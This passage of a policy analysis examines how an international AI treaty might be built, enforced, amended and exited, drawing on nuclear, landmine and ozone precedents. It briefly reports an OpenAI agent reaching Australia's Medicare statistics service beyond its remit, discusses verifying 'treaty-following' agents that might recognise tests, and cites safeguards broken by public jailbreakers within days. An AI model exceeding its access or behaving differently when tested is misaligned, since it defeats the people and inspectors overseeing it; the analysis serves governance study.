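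The nuclear powers could not join the zone, so negotiators wrote a separate protocol in which they promise to respect the ban and not to use nuclear weapons against the parties. All five recognised nuclear powers had ratified it by 1979. States in the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia later set up their own zones. They could copy the idea easily because few of them had a weapons programme to give up.

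An AI coalition could use both a waiver and a protocol for outsiders. The waiver would let a few states begin without waiting for a difficult neighbour. The protocol would let the United States or China make a limited promise, such as warning members about escaped AI agents, without accepting licences or inspections. But they might not ratify it. None of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states has ratified the equivalent protocol for Southeast Asia's nuclear-weapon-free zone, partly because they object to how much sea the zone covers.

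The Argentine-Brazilian agreement on nuclear inspections is the most demanding of the four. Each country had a secret nuclear programme under military rule and suspected the other of wanting a bomb. After civilians returned to power, the two presidents visited each other's sensitive plants in the late 1980s, and in 1991 the governments created ABACC, an agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. A further agreement brought in the IAEA, which can reach its own conclusions.

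People have suggested the mutual nuclear inspections used by Argentina and Brazil for the Middle East, South Asia and the Korean peninsula, but nobody there has adopted them. Argentina and Brazil had roughly equal nuclear programmes, neither had a bomb, and both new governments wanted to control their armed forces. Few pairs of rivals meet those conditions. The United States and China do not meet them in AI, because they suspect each other far more and have much more to lose.

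The practice of building trust through visits before signing anything could transfer to AI. Japan and South Korea, for example, could let each other's officials count chips at a few data centres. They would learn which inspection methods work, and a wider treaty could adopt those.

### Beginning without the United States and China

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned in November that the lack of global AI governance was an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026). Canada is a middle power, a term with no settled definition. Schwab and colleagues apply it to places that host no frontier developer but influence how others use and regulate AI. France and Canada both qualify under this definition because the largest models from Mistral AI and Cohere fall below the frontier.

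One reason to start now is that waiting would give Washington and Beijing a veto over everyone else. Middle powers also have many gaps to fill in their own AI rules. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, only 22 per cent of the provisions on general-purpose AI were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction required developers to have their models evaluated, and almost no evaluation body could act on what it found. Governments could fix much of this without first agreeing on which AI abilities to prohibit.

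Early work could also be useful after a disaster. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House argument that serious global coordination will become possible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where existing institutions can manage it. States negotiated the nuclear notification convention within months of Chernobyl partly because the IAEA already existed. If middle powers had already agreed on contact points, report forms and tests, an alarmed US government could adopt them in weeks.

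The usual precedent for a coalition of this kind is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Canada led the process, which went ahead with support from Norway and other states but without the United States, Russia or China. The treaty took effect in March 1999, fifteen months after it opened for signature, and more than 160 states have since joined. Production and trade fell sharply, even among some countries that did not join.

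The landmine comparison is misleading in one respect, however, because many of the states that joined that treaty had mines of their own to give up. A middle-power treaty on frontier training would mostly restrict companies in other countries.

### How much a bloc could achieve

Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, makes this objection more broadly. He argues that the EU's law has faltered, that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that international agreements cannot bind a US government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. In his view, technology rules could once reach across borders because few politicians noticed them, but politicians now notice rules on AI. He recommends that middle powers focus on how people deploy AI within their borders.

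The location of computing power supports him on training. Most of the leading computing power is in the United States and much of the rest is in China, so a coalition that included neither would have few frontier training runs to license, and its shutdown power would reach only its own data centres. The United States is also competing for the same partners, although Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports opposition in Europe to its attempt to upgrade a US-led AI alliance.

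A bloc has some leverage, mainly through its customers. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea together have more than 700 million people, most of them in rich countries. If they provided 30 per cent of a developer's profits, it would be worth accepting a reporting duty that cost 1 per cent of profits to keep that business. But if a rule delayed every new model by six months and rivals moved ahead in the meantime, the developer might lose more than 30 per cent of its profits and do better to leave. A bloc can therefore use market access to secure reporting, testing and security, but probably not a halt to training.

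That is still enough to reach some conduct outside the bloc. The coalition could require any company that sells frontier models to its residents to report breaches of control by all the company's systems, including those it never releases. If Australia had belonged to such a group, OpenAI would have had to report its agent's access to the Medicare statistics service to sell in any member country, even though the model was internal.

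Chip-making equipment gives middle powers more leverage, but it is harder to use precisely. ASML is Dutch, two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean, and Japanese firms supply many of the chemicals that chip factories need. Together, these countries could slow the growth of computing power everywhere, but the effect would take a year or more because developers' existing chips would keep working. ASML also makes key parts of its machines in the United States, which gives Washington some control over where they are sold. After pressure from Washington, the Dutch government has blocked ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China since 2019. The Netherlands has not yet used that power against American wishes, and it depends on the United States for much of its defence.

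Talent is the weakest of the three as a threat, because a democratic government can hardly stop researchers from moving to California. It is more useful for building expertise. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tested leading American models. American developers would want testing from a coalition with staff that good, because they could give all its members one respected set of results instead of repeating the tests in each country.

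Leicht is probably right that middle powers cannot control frontier training, but they can do more than regulate use at home. Their best first agreement would cover incident reports, shared testing and each member's power to stop agents on its own servers. They could leave training licences for a later protocol that the United States and China help to write.

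## Enforcement and its obstacles

Market access gives middle powers influence over companies, but little over a government that has decided to break the treaty. Such a government may have its own chips and army, and perhaps a veto at the United Nations. Researchers have paid far more attention to detecting breaches than to responding to them. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis stops at detection, and Scher and Thiergart's leaves out enforcement.

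### When compliance pays

Suppose a state gains G from an undetected breach and loses S from a breach detected in time, and the probability of timely detection is p. Relative to compliance, the expected value of a breach is (1 - p)G - pS. This is negative, making compliance the better choice, when p is greater than G/(G + S).

If G is 10 and S is 30, in any unit, compliance is the better choice when the chance of timely detection is above 25 per cent. If G rises to 30, the threshold is 50 per cent. The table also shows the penalty needed at two detection rates from earlier examples, 20 per cent for a system that is weak on hidden clusters and 68 per cent for three methods with a shared blind spot.

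| Gain from an undetected breach | Detection needed if the penalty is 30 | Penalty needed at 20% detection | Penalty needed at 68% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 40 | 5 |
| 30 | 50% | 120 | 14 |
| 90 | 75% | 360 | 42 |

If a violation has a 20 per cent chance of being detected, the penalty has to be four times the gain to deter it, and few governments could impose that on a large rival. Reducing the gain may be easier. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long.

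A penalty deters only if other states impose it. If inspectors detect 60 per cent of breaches in time but the parties agree on a response in only half of those cases, a violator has a 30 per cent chance of being penalised.

### Why a lead in AI makes cheating more tempting

A country that secretly trains a much more capable AI might gain far more than one that breaks a fishing treaty to catch more fish. It might get a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on its rivals. That would raise G enormously. It would also reduce S, since the country could ignore sanctions or force others to lift them.

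Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) conclude in *Against racing to AGI* that enforcement would need to be very strong and might have to respond even to small breaches. They found few concrete proposals for such enforcement. They have also challenged the assumption that the winner of an AI race would gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, G is smaller than many people fear, but a government's decision depends on how large it believes G is.

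Detecting a violation after the violator has taken the lead is no better than not detecting it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that have paused frontier development, one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster.

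Gan's payoffs give G = 0.7 and S = 1.5, so inspectors need a 32 per cent chance of finding a breach before the follower catches up. The table shows how their chance changes if they only just meet that standard on the first day and never work faster.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Chance of detection in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 32% |
| 6 | 10.3 | 28% |
| 12 | 8.6 | 24% |
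| 18 | 7.1 | 20% |
| 24 | 5.7 | 17% |

By month 24, inspectors would have to find breaches at about twice the original rate. In Gan's main example, the agreement can last about 19 months before the necessary monitoring costs more than the two countries are willing to pay. If a government needs two months to respond after detecting a breach, the agreement can last only 11 months.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and does not offer these dates as forecasts. Catching up also might not be decisive, because in the same model a leader that stayed paused for the full 36 months would still reach the highest level of AI first. At a detection rate of 32 per cent, 68 per cent of secret attempts would succeed, so the agreement depends on the rival making the same calculation and deciding not to try.

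Faster checks would help enforce the treaty more than harsher penalties would. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers near-real-time verification, which might leave a violator only hours to complete a decisive action. But this depends on chip features that do not yet exist in a secure form.

### Cheats and conditional cooperators

Some governments would comply without any threat of punishment if they could be sure that others were complying too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, and assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that harms both. They find four possible situations:

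- **Safe harmony:** both states pause, because each fears catastrophe more than it wants to win.
- **Trust:** both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears being the only one to pause.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.
- **Preemption:** each races whatever the other does. This is most likely when they are nearly level.

Penalties are essential under preemption, and under subversion they are needed to deter the laggard. Under trust, the two states mainly need inspections, and very harsh penalties could discourage them from joining because each would fear a false accusation.

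Uncertainty about a rival's intentions is dangerous in itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that does not know whether its rival would abuse a decisive advantage, and so might attack before the rival gains one.

A treaty can also reduce the temptation to cheat. Roussel and colleagues find that a joint pause is stable over a wider range of conditions when the winner's advantage is smaller, so an agreement to share the benefits of AI could replace part of the penalty for cheating. They also argue that fear of losing control of AI is growing, which would make a pause more attractive to governments. But much of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, which may reveal little about the few people who would make the decision.

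### Penalties and vetoes

The table compares the main responses to a breach.

| Response | Who can block it | Cost to the enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing trade benefits | Nobody, but it has little effect if the violator's main customers refuse to take part | Lost imports, including AI services that local firms use |
| Denying chips | Any of the few countries that make advanced chips or the machines to produce them | Lost sales, and possibly a new foreign competitor |
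| Economic sanctions | Nobody, if states act separately; any permanent member of the Security Council, if they want the UN to order them | Lost trade, and retaliation |
| Referral to the Security Council | Any permanent member can veto the action that should follow | Mostly time |
| Disrupting the violator's AI development | Nobody in advance, apart from the violator's own defences | Retaliation, and possibly war |

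Trade benefits have worked when states combined pressure with help. In 1995, Russia admitted that it would miss the Montreal Protocol's 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The other parties restricted its CFC exports, and donors helped pay to close the factories, which stopped production in 2000. But Russia was short of money and had no strategic reason to keep making CFCs.

A government would give up advanced AI much less readily than CFCs. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) contrasts a CFC market of about $10 billion with the $4 trillion value of the chip designer Nvidia. Comparing a market's size with a company's share value exaggerates the difference, but AI is clearly worth more.

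States could also act against companies. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, calls on every country to exclude AI companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. A country could do this without accusing another government of a breach, which makes it easier to start. However, exclusion would not affect a military laboratory that sells nothing.

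**Denying chips** would target the violator's AI programme directly, but the nuclear precedent is discouraging. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and the main exporting countries formed a group to control nuclear exports. India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, still built an arsenal, and in 2008 the exporters made an exception to their rules for it.

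Chips wear out and become outdated faster than reactors, so a long embargo might do more damage to an AI programme than to a nuclear one, but only after a year or so. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests making chips that deactivate themselves when their owner breaks the rules. This would work much faster than an embargo if the technology were ready.

**Sanctions** have had the most effect on countries with small economies, but even there they have often failed to change policy. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear programme in 2006, and all UN members must apply them. Scher points out that compliance has been widespread. North Korea still carried out five more nuclear tests by 2017. In 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

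Cutting trade with the United States or China would cost most countries a great deal, while cutting trade with North Korea costs them almost nothing. The United States and China can also retaliate. When China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets during its tariff dispute with the United States in 2025, some carmakers had to halt production.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's system deals with serious breaches by **referral to the Security Council**. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Council in February 2003, a month after the country announced it was leaving the treaty. The Council imposed its first sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test. The 44 months between referral and sanctions are more than three times the longest catch-up time in Gan's table. Referral would be useless against the United States or China, since either could veto any action against itself.

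The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was better designed because a veto could not protect Iran from sanctions. If a participant formally complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China disputed the move's validity. An AI treaty could make an agreed penalty start within days of a technical finding of a breach unless a large majority voted against it. However, Iran accepted such a rule from a weak position, and the two leading AI powers would have little reason to accept one.

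A party could also respond to a breach by resuming its own AI development, which nobody could veto. This is the only punishment in Gan's model. The threat is credible only if the party would rather race than stay paused while its rival advances. With Gan's numbers, which include a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a two-sided race, the party would rather race. If that chance were above about 53 per cent, it would rather stay paused. The threat would therefore be least credible from the governments that most fear a race and so most want a treaty.

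### The last resort in the MIRI draft

The main MIRI draft sets out a series of responses to suspected breaches that can end in the use of force. A state that suspects a breach first asks the suspected state for an explanation, which is due within five days. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", which may include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres.

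Scher and colleagues describe these actions as a last resort. Except in emergencies, states must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Any attack must be proportionate and based on credible evidence. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other parties agree not to retaliate.

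Scher and colleagues argue that governments would consider force anyway if they believed that superintelligence threatened everyone, and that writing this down makes deterrence clearer and abuse harder. The claim about abuse is weak for China and the United States, the two states that matter most. Any party can act without prior approval from the council, which only reviews the action afterwards. Because the council decides by consensus, either state could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

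The draft also relies on a broad reading of self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. A treaty can't set the Charter aside, and a promise among parties not to treat such attacks as aggression would not bind a country that has not joined.

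Force has also had mixed results. Iraq responded to the Osirak attack with a larger, secret programme. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the effect was still unclear when Scher spoke about the strikes two months later.

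An attack on a data centre in the United States or China would risk nuclear war, so the clause could deter only weaker states. The clause would also make false alarms, which are common in verification, much more dangerous, because a state might bomb an innocent site. Sabotage that slows a project without killing anyone would be less dangerous, but the victim could still mistake it for the start of a wider attack.

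### The United States, China and the Security Council

None of these responses is likely while the United States opposes international control of AI. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that he also compared people who warn about AI with those who warn about climate change.

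The Security Council discussed frontier AI the next day, at a meeting that France convened. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the meeting as the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI gives more people access to knowledge they could use in cyber, biological and chemical attacks, which would make AI a matter for the Council.

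Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or restrict it through new global structures, and offered to share the technology's benefits with allies, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* records that he took the same position at the Council a year earlier, rejecting "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". The Hugging Face incident had evidently not changed his position. But the United States does not object to every agreement on AI, since the White House announced the incident channel with China two days after the meeting.

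China's ambassador, Fu Cong, was more favourable to international rules. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he wanted the United Nations to be the main forum and called for a global framework with broad consensus. He also asked for better emergency response and cooperation across borders. But he condemned exclusive technology blocs that force countries to choose sides, and said every state has the right to choose its own AI products.

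Fu repeated much of this at another Council debate on 24 November. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that he warned against technological barriers and against overstretching the idea of national security. He also opposed using a technological advantage to violate another state's sovereignty. China could accept a UN framework on these terms, but it would probably object if a group of American allies enforced one by withholding chips. MIRI's Protective Actions would be even harder to reconcile with China's position.

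The heads of three AI companies also addressed the September meeting. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for dealing with misuse and loss of control. According to Aguirre's summary, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face requested international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. None of these requests, as reported, includes a penalty for a state that breaks the rules.

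The companies' preference for US leadership may also be a problem. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) reported OpenAI's proposal two days before the meeting. China would probably regard a US-led coalition as one of the blocs that Fu condemned. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Council that he would seek a single set of global standards when the United Kingdom leads the G20 in 2027, but the G20 cannot enforce them.

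The American and Chinese positions leave some room for bilateral deals and possibly for joint pressure on third countries, but very little for any body that could punish either power.

### Responsibility for an agent's actions

Even willing governments would face legal difficulties, because treaties bind states while companies build and run most AI systems. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for what its agencies do. It is generally responsible for a private company's conduct only if the company exercises government powers or acts on the state's instructions or under its control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them.

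The United States would probably not be responsible for the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's health statistics service, because nobody in the American government ordered or controlled it. A treaty could address this by giving each state its own duties, such as licensing developers and stopping dangerous agents. Australia could then complain that the United States had failed to supervise OpenAI, without having to show that the American government was behind the intrusion.

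Responsibility is harder to assign when several countries are involved in running an agent. Suppose a company in Canada employs an engineer in India, who runs agents on rented chips in Malaysia, and the agents break into a hospital in Kenya. Canada, India and Malaysia could each plausibly blame another. Scher and colleagues anticipate that prohibited research could be spread across countries in a similar way, and would forbid every party to help with it, including by funding, hosting or supervising it. If a treaty extended that rule to dangerous agents, Kenya could hold each of the other three governments to its own duty without having to prove which one was in charge.

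Kenya would still need evidence. OpenAI helped Hugging Face identify its attacker, but a government hiding a breach would not volunteer such help. Baker and colleagues list ambiguous findings and attribution among the wider challenges for verification, but think these may be manageable.

A state injured by a breach may respond with proportionate countermeasures, such as suspending a trade concession it would otherwise owe. If it targets the wrong country, it breaks the law itself. Logs that record an agent's developer, operator and host would reduce this risk, and the treaty could treat a state that fails to produce them as responsible until it shows otherwise.

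If Malaysia had not joined the treaty, it would have no treaty obligations to Kenya, but it would still have a general duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. The International Court of Justice applied that rule against Albania in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships. The word "knowingly" makes the rule much weaker for AI, because a government that never inspects its data centres can truthfully deny knowing about the harm. The parties could still refuse to sell chips to Malaysia, or make sales conditional on inspections, as certification schemes would.

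### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Some of these problems would be smaller if the agents refused to carry out breaches. *Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents that generally obey their operators but refuse actions that violate a designated treaty. For example, if an intelligence agency told such an agent to break into a foreign electricity company, the agent would check the instruction against the treaty, find a ban on attacking critical infrastructure and decline.

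The proposal is meant to solve two problems. Governments dislike letting foreign inspectors watch how they use AI, and agents may find loopholes the drafters missed. If states could trust each other's agents to comply, they would need less monitoring. The idea builds on existing practice, because companies already train models to follow written principles, and Scale AI has marketed a military model trained partly on the laws of war.

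The paper covers only agents that states deploy. It would attribute these agents' actions to the state that deployed them, which would remove much of the argument about responsibility. It rejects legal personhood for agents as unnecessary and possibly harmful. Agents would interpret the treaty under the ordinary rules of the Vienna Convention or under special rules, and a tribunal or similar body would settle disputes.

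As the paper acknowledges, leaving out private agents is a large limitation, because OpenAI's agents would not have been covered. A treaty could fill this gap by licensing developers only if their agents refuse to break the treaty's rules.

Whether rivals could trust one another to build such agents is a separate matter. Suppose China tells the United States that all its military agents follow the treaty. American inspectors would have to check several things, and each is difficult:

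- **Does the model refuse?** Inspectors could test it, but a model may recognise a test. Even a model that refuses 99 per cent of the time would give way at least once in 500 independent attempts with a probability of 99.3 per cent.
- **Is the tested model the one in use?** The operator could retrain it after the test, and hardware checks on its software would be only partly effective against a state.
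- **Are there other agents?** A government could show inspectors its obedient agents and run a second set in secret. The second set could run on few enough chips to hide.
- **Does the agent know the facts?** An officer could tell it that the foreign network is a practice target, or divide the attack among several agents so that each step looks harmless.

Answering the first two questions would require access to some of a government's most sensitive models, the kind of intrusion the proposal is supposed to avoid. Governments may also refuse to rely on agents that can disobey orders in wartime. An enemy could exploit the safeguard by planting false evidence that a lawful operation would breach the treaty.

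Treaty-following agents would be more useful to states that intend to comply than to those that don't. An official who does not know the treaty well could not break it by accident, and an agent under pressure to finish a task would have a reason to stop before it entered another country's systems. A government that wanted to cheat would have to deceive its agents or retrain them, which takes time and involves more people who might report it. That makes cheating a little more likely to be detected, but a rival with much to lose would still want inspectors.

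## Changing, relaxing and leaving the agreement

Few governments would accept inspections and limits on their AI industries without knowing how they could later change the terms or leave. A treaty also needs rules for amending it, because better algorithms can make a fixed compute threshold obsolete within a few years. The parties may have to tighten the limits as training gets cheaper, or loosen them if safety research succeeds.

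### Three ways to change the rules

Ordinarily, the parties adopt an amendment and each state then decides whether to ratify it. The amendment normally binds only the states that accept it, so different parties can have different duties for years.

A faster method is to put technical details in an annex that the parties can change without ratification. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, if the executive council recommends a change to the lists of chemicals, the change is approved unless a party objects within 90 days. If one objects, all the parties decide. Even this can be slow. Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, but the decision to list such agents took effect only in June 2020. Some treaties also let a state opt out of a change. Members of the International Whaling Commission voted for a ban on commercial whaling in 1982, but Norway objected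 in time, so its commercial whaling is still legal.

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) has an adjustment procedure that allows no opt-out. The secretariat must send out a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will vote on it. An approved adjustment takes effect without ratification, normally six months after the official notice. The parties have made adjustments at seven meetings. In 1990 they replaced the original 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996.

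Adding a new chemical to the list requires an amendment. The table compares how long adjustments and amendments took to enter into force. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) gives the date for the first adjustments, and the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) gives the date for the 1995 adjustments.

| Meeting | Adjustments: time until binding on all parties | Amendment: time until binding on states that had ratified |
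|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | 8 months | 25 months |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 10 months | 19 months |
| Vienna, December 1995 | 8 months | No amendment |
| Kigali, October 2016 | No adjustment | 27 months |

An AI treaty could treat a new compute threshold as an adjustment and a new kind of duty, such as a limit on the number of agents, as an amendment. But even an adjustment takes about 14 months from proposal to effect. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls about eightfold in those 14 months. The parties could shorten both six-month periods, or agree in advance that the threshold falls by a set factor each year unless they vote otherwise. An automatic cut would avoid the delay, but nobody knows the right factor.

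The voting rule would be contentious. Until a 1990 amendment, the countries voting for an adjustment to the Montreal Protocol had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, according to the text published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. A similar rule based on computing power would let the United States veto every change. Without such a veto, it might object to being bound by votes it had lost. In 2006 a US appeals court refused to enforce some decisions of the protocol's parties as American law, partly because that would raise constitutional problems. Congress would therefore probably have to authorise a regulator in advance to apply new thresholds.

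Scher and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by requiring very few states to approve a change. Their draft also lets the treaty's technical body redefine which AI research is restricted. The treaty could then adapt quickly, but most parties would have little say over what their scientists may study.

### When to loosen the limits

A relaxation condition loosens the treaty's restrictions once it is met. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper from July, examines what such conditions should be. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have capped training compute and cannot switch off one another's chips. Parties would raise the cap in steps as they met the conditions, and a high enough cap would in effect end the agreement.

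Finke surveyed eight treaties or treaty families for precedents.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice needed to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| START and New START (US and Soviet or Russian nuclear arms) | 15 and 10 years, with extensions of up to 5 | 6 months, then 3 | Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023; both have expired |
| Washington Naval Treaty | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years, ending it for everyone | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
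| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, then unlimited | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Unlimited | 12 months | Nobody has left |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody has left |
| Paris Agreement on climate | Unlimited | 1 year, after 3 years in force | The United States has left twice |
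| Vienna ozone convention and Montreal Protocol | Unlimited | 1 year, after an initial 4 years | Nobody has left |

None of these treaties sets a test for when its restrictions are no longer needed. Their exit rules mostly cover states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. Many supporters of an AI treaty, by contrast, want its restrictions to end once developers can build advanced systems safely.

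Finke proposes four criteria for a good condition and ranks them in the following order. **Accuracy** means the condition is met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper. **Preservation of sovereignty** means a state keeps a plausible way out if its own view of the risks changes. **Verifiability** means all parties can tell whether the condition has been met. **Precedent** means similar conditions have worked before. Finke also grades seven options.

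| Option | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
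| Leaving the conditions to be specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

The grades for an absence of incidents look too generous. Systems that are safe under a cap may not be safe above it, as the paper points out, and courts may struggle to decide whether a system or its user caused the harm. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also stage an incident. Governments that want the cap raised seem to have at least as strong an incentive not to report incidents, which would weaken the reporting system the treaty depends on.

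A global AI project would reduce the pressure to race, but its managers would still have to decide when to go further. If the cap could be lifted only once a particular country took part, that country could keep the cap in place by staying out.

"Preparedness" covers safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. It is the only option that Finke grades high on accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a legal test. The parties could ask a council of experts whether lifting the cap would substantially raise the chance of human extinction over, say, 25 years. Governments might not accept the answer, since some worry more about unemployment or are less cautious than the experts.

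A narrower technical test would be easier to apply but could mislead. In one trial that Finke describes, paid testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's safeguards, and none found a method that worked on every test question. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Governments that relied on the first result would have loosened the treaty's limits too early.

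Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The cap would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions for lifting it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. The parties would have to approve these conditions. If they could not agree by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end. Finke models this on the ozone convention, which began with research and left the limits to a protocol, but puts the limits first because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

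This is a sensible way to start without settling every scientific dispute, but it has two weaknesses. A fixed end date favours any government that wants the limits gone. Such a government could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension, while its companies stockpiled chips for the day the cap expired. The Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with this by letting a majority of parties decide on its extension after 25 years, and in 1995 they made it permanent.

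The other weakness is that a fixed compute cap becomes less restrictive over time. Even if the compute needed for a given capability falls only threefold a year, after five years a run at 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took about 2.4 x 10^26 at the start. Finke accepts that a cap would not stop progress. If the conditions for relaxing the cap took five years to meet, the cap would need regular cuts in the meantime, so the procedure for adjusting it is at least as important as the conditions for relaxing it.

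### Leaving under the law of treaties

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty as the treaty provides, or at any time if every other party consents. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 lets a state leave without that consent only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. The state must then give at least twelve months' notice.

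North Korea tested these rules in 1997, when it tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) recounts that the UN Secretary-General held that it could leave only if all the other parties agreed. North Korea apparently accepted this and later submitted an overdue report under the treaty. Members of an AI treaty without an exit clause might likewise need every other party's consent to leave. Humphrey Waldock, who worked on an early draft of the rule, proposed listing disarmament treaties among those that continue indefinitely, but states never adopted the list. It is also unclear whether Article 56 binds countries outside the Vienna Convention, such as the United States.

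Article 62 lets a party leave after a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties they still have to perform. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) reports that legal scholars disagree about whether the rule works in practice. Finke thinks it might apply if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. That seems doubtful, because anyone negotiating an AI treaty would foresee this. In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected a similar argument from Hungary, which had tried to abandon a dam project with Slovakia partly because of new environmental knowledge.

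A treaty that states cannot leave may also attract fewer members. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes an exit clause as insurance for a state that worries about what others will do after it joins. States use these clauses, but not often. Helfer cites a count of 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, from only 191 of 5,416 multilateral treaties.

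### "Extraordinary events" and North Korea

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave if the party itself decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain what the events were.

North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, citing American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It claimed that only one day of the old notice period remained, so its withdrawal would take effect almost immediately. The parties have never formally settled whether North Korea has left. Many do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United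 States still treats North Korea as a party in breach of the treaty.

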